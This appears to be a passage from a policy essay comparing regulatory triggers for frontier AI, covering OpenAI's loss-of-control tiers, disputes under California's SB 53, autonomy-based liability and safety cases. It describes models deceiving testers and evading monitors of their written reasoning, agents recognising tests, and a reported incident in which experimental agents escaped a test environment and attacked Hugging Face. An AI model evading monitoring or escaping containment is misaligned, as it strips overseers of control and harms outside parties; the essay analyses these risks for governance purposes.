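OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both sets of rules. The framework sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI still uses its separate Preparedness Framework for its own decisions.

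| Loss-of-control tier | Ability | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Hides so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

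The tiers are based on the assumption that ability and evasion rise together. Tier 2 doesn't fit a model with expert skills that never hides anything, or one that is mediocre at programming but excellent at avoiding monitors. OpenAI would have to decide whether ability or evasion matters more in these cases, and that decision could determine which safeguards apply.

It is also hard to confirm that a model belongs in Tier 3. By definition, monitoring can't reliably detect whether a Tier 3 model is evading control, so finding no violations might mean that the model is safe or that it has evaded the monitor. Testers can plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches, but they can't be sure a model would hide its own violations in the same way.

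### Disputes over OpenAI's tiers

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyberattacks. The group argued that this tier required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

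OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had explained its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

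Both sides accepted the tier but disagreed about its consequences. OpenAI's answer also depended on a second measurement, of the model's long-range autonomy. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test. An enforcer would therefore have had to interpret a sentence OpenAI had written and then review the company's judgement of the model's autonomy.

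The second dispute was about missing risk tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. After publishing its Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. It assessed them under the Preparedness Framework instead.

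For cyberattacks, this may be mostly a difference in labels, because the Critical line that Astra crossed closely resembles Tier 3. The problem is more serious for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It could cite the Frontier Governance Framework, which says OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But the same document says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms.

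SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are older and broader than SB 53, as Barmann (2026) reported that day in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

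The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The case arose from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of experimental agents left OpenAI's test environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether any of this broke the law.

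Under the state's main theory, a court doesn't have to assign the agents a level. It can consider what OpenAI told people, what the company did and whether its precautions were adequate, as it would under any standard. A few days earlier, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on a similar basis in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Such cases can address conduct that nobody anticipated when setting tiers, but they usually begin after something has gone wrong.

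### Liability that follows autonomy

Interface would use autonomy levels to decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. The user would bear most of the liability at low levels, where they direct a narrow agent. More of it would shift to the companies that built the agent at high levels, where the agent chooses how to pursue a broad goal, often with open access to the internet.

The argument for tying liability to an agent's level of autonomy is that the person with the most control usually has the best chance of preventing harm. Interface also expects the scheme to improve products, because developers who face stricter liability for a Level 5 agent than for a Level 3 one have a reason to add spending limits, records of the agent's actions and a way to stop the agent.

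Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, Interface's main model, uses a single test for self-driving, backed by a government authorisation, although Interface describes it as relying on levels of autonomy. The Act is therefore a better precedent for one clear transfer of responsibility than for a gradual transfer over five levels. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable authorisation, so users have no official assurance that an agent is safe.

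The proposal is also unclear about when liability begins to move away from the user. In its summary, this happens at Levels 3 and 4, but in the fuller explanation, liability stays with the user at Levels 1 to 3 and moves at Levels 4 and 5. The levels also combine control with the breadth of an agent's tasks and its access to tools, which makes some agents hard to place. For example, one agent might have access to the whole internet but ask before every step, while another acts freely inside a sealed database.

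Interface itself raises the main objection, moral hazard. Users of Level 5 agents may run them carelessly if they pay for none of the damage. Suppose an agent's work would cause an expected $80 of damage to other people. A $10 safeguard paid for by the developer would reduce the expected damage by $60, and a $5 check paid for by the user would reduce it by another $12.

| Who pays for the damage | Developer adds the $10 safeguard | User makes the $5 check |
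|---|---|---|
| Developer pays all | Yes, because it saves $60 | No, because the user saves nothing |
| User pays all | No, unless customers demand it | Yes, because it saves $12 |
| Each pays half | Yes, because it saves $30 | Yes, because it saves $6 |

A fixed split won't suit every case, since the user would skip the check if their share fell to 30 per cent. But the example supports Interface's conclusion that neither side should escape liability completely. Courts could consider the level when deciding what care to expect from each side, without letting it settle the question. They would need records of what the agent did and which settings the user chose, and Interface recommends mandatory logging.

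### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues against developing agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, which it calls fully autonomous. Its reason is that the risk to people increases as users give up more control. It favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people retain some control.

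Their best argument is that some agents' actions can't be fully foreseen. If an agent can act only through a fixed list of tools, its developer can examine what each tool might do. But nobody can complete that list once the agent can write new tools and run them without restriction, so a supervisor can't prepare for every possible failure and an insurer can hardly estimate the largest loss.

The July incident is an example of this danger, but it also shows a problem with the definition. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to contain the agents, so if a ban applied only to agents designed without constraints, OpenAI could have argued that it was complying until the agents escaped. If the ban applied to any agent that could break its constraints, a regulator would first have to measure the agent's hacking ability, so the ban would depend on a capability test.

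A more basic objection is that risk rises with autonomy only if other things stay the same. An agent that writes and runs code inside an isolated computer may be less dangerous than a supervised agent with access to a bank's payment system. Supervision also adds little control if the person approves almost everything. A ban on developing highly autonomous agents would apply even to researchers who study them to learn how to contain them. A ban on connecting such agents to public networks would avoid this, and inspectors could check whether an agent is connected.

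### Regulating the company

A legislature can also place duties on the developer as a whole. California does this in part with its $500 million revenue threshold, which includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Inspectors can read revenue from audited accounts, and a company can't lower it by running a test badly.

This kind of regulation suits dangers that arise inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so a law that applied only from public release would have come too late. A company's security team, monitoring and treatment of employees who report problems affect every model it builds, so inspectors would examine them once for the company instead of again for each model.

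The revenue threshold also spares small companies some heavy costs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's stronger security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required substantial computing power. A small competitor might not be able to afford the same measures.

A company with little revenue can build a dangerous model. A start-up might spend $3 billion of its investors' money on research before it earns anything, and it would fall below California's revenue threshold. A threshold based on research spending would cover it, though the company might try to avoid that threshold by classifying some of its computing costs as product development. A legislature could also apply the duties to any company that exceeds either threshold.

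### Limits on estimated risk

Autonomy and capability levels, compute and revenue are all proxies for risk. A law could instead limit risk directly, as regulators do in some older industries. Aircraft designers, for example, generally have to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which usually means a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

An AI developer would have to estimate the chance of each step towards a disaster. Suppose a capable group has a 10 per cent chance of attempting an attack with the model in a given year. If so, the model has a 1 per cent chance of giving it decisive help, and with that help the attack has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of a disaster that year is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

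Nobody knows these numbers well. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370, so a legal limit of 1 in 10,000 would not help decide whether to release the model. Experience would not resolve the uncertainty either, because a regulator would need about 30,000 system-years without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual rate was below the limit.

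Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company won't deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", considering both the size and the probability of the harm. The framework's account of how OpenAI accepts risk sets no numerical limit. This avoids false precision, but outsiders can't tell how much risk would be too much.

Numerical estimates can be useful even without a fixed limit. If a developer has to publish the three probabilities above, people who know more about weapons or criminals can check its assumptions. They may disagree with one of the numbers, and the developer can then improve the safeguard that matters most.

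### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues that a system is safe enough. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this agent will not damage outside networks during training", and divides it into smaller claims about what the agent can do, how its computers are isolated and how its actions are monitored. The developer supports each smaller claim with tests, designs and records, and a reviewer looks for gaps.

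The strength of a safety argument depends heavily on how its parts combine. If safety requires three independent claims to be true, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has only an 86 per cent chance of holding. If any one of three independent safeguards is enough, and each works 90 per cent of the time, at least one will work 99.9 per cent of the time. But the safeguards may fail together, because an agent that has learned to recognise tests may also be good at avoiding monitors.

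OpenAI moved towards this approach after the July incident. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge as models grow, which makes a safety case for a model less rigorous than one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

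OpenAI's early guidelines for these documents cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. In November OpenAI set out protections for each stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after public release. A law could require a safety case whenever a model moves to a new stage, because an outsider can confirm when staff or customers gained access without judging how capable the model is.

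A safety case can account for combinations of capabilities and operating conditions that a level scheme misses. For example, a model with dangerous hacking skills might be acceptable on an isolated computer but not with an internet connection. A safety case also lets a developer respond to a new danger without waiting for someone to define another tier.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the claims and gathers the evidence. It has a reason to look for evidence that supports them and may overlook a failure that nobody has imagined. A regulator would need experts who could challenge the argument, and competent experts might disagree. A weak regulator might approve a long document because it couldn't find the mistake in it.

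A legislature that requires safety cases has to decide who must write them. If every chatbot developer had to, reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless products. California's rules for automated vehicles require a safety case only from companies that need a permit, and an AI law could similarly use compute, spending or a move from research to release as the trigger.

### The triggers under the three tests

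| Trigger | Order: does higher include lower? | Risk: does higher mean more danger? | Decidability: can an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes for operations, no for abilities | Roughly, though the link changes as methods improve | Mostly, from hardware and training records |
| Company revenue or research spending | Yes for money | Weakly, and small developers may escape | Yes, from audited accounts, though companies can reclassify spending |
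| Company-written capability tiers | Often within one danger, but loss-of-control tiers mix several abilities | Yes, if the company chose the right abilities | Only partly, because the company runs and interprets the tests |
| Autonomy levels for liability | Partly, because Interface mixes control, breadth and access | Better for dividing responsibility than for predicting harm | Yes in some cases, with fixed settings and good records |
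| Ban on fully autonomous agents | Needs only one line | Only if tools, access and reliability are similar | Difficult when an agent may escape its limits |
| Limit on estimated risk | Yes, by definition | Yes, if the estimate is right | Poorly, because estimates vary too widely |
| Safety case | Needs no order | Yes, if the argument is sound | Only with expert reviewers, who may disagree |

The triggers that outsiders can check most easily tend to be the least closely related to danger. Lawmakers can combine triggers, using compute or spending to decide who must test and a safety case to decide whether a particular use is acceptable. But reviewers then see only the models that the first trigger catches. If a compute line captures 90 per cent of dangerous models and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those, the system finds 72 per cent, and even perfect reviewers could not raise that figure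 above 90 per cent. The EU can address this gap by designating models below its compute line, but only if officials learn about such a model before it does harm.
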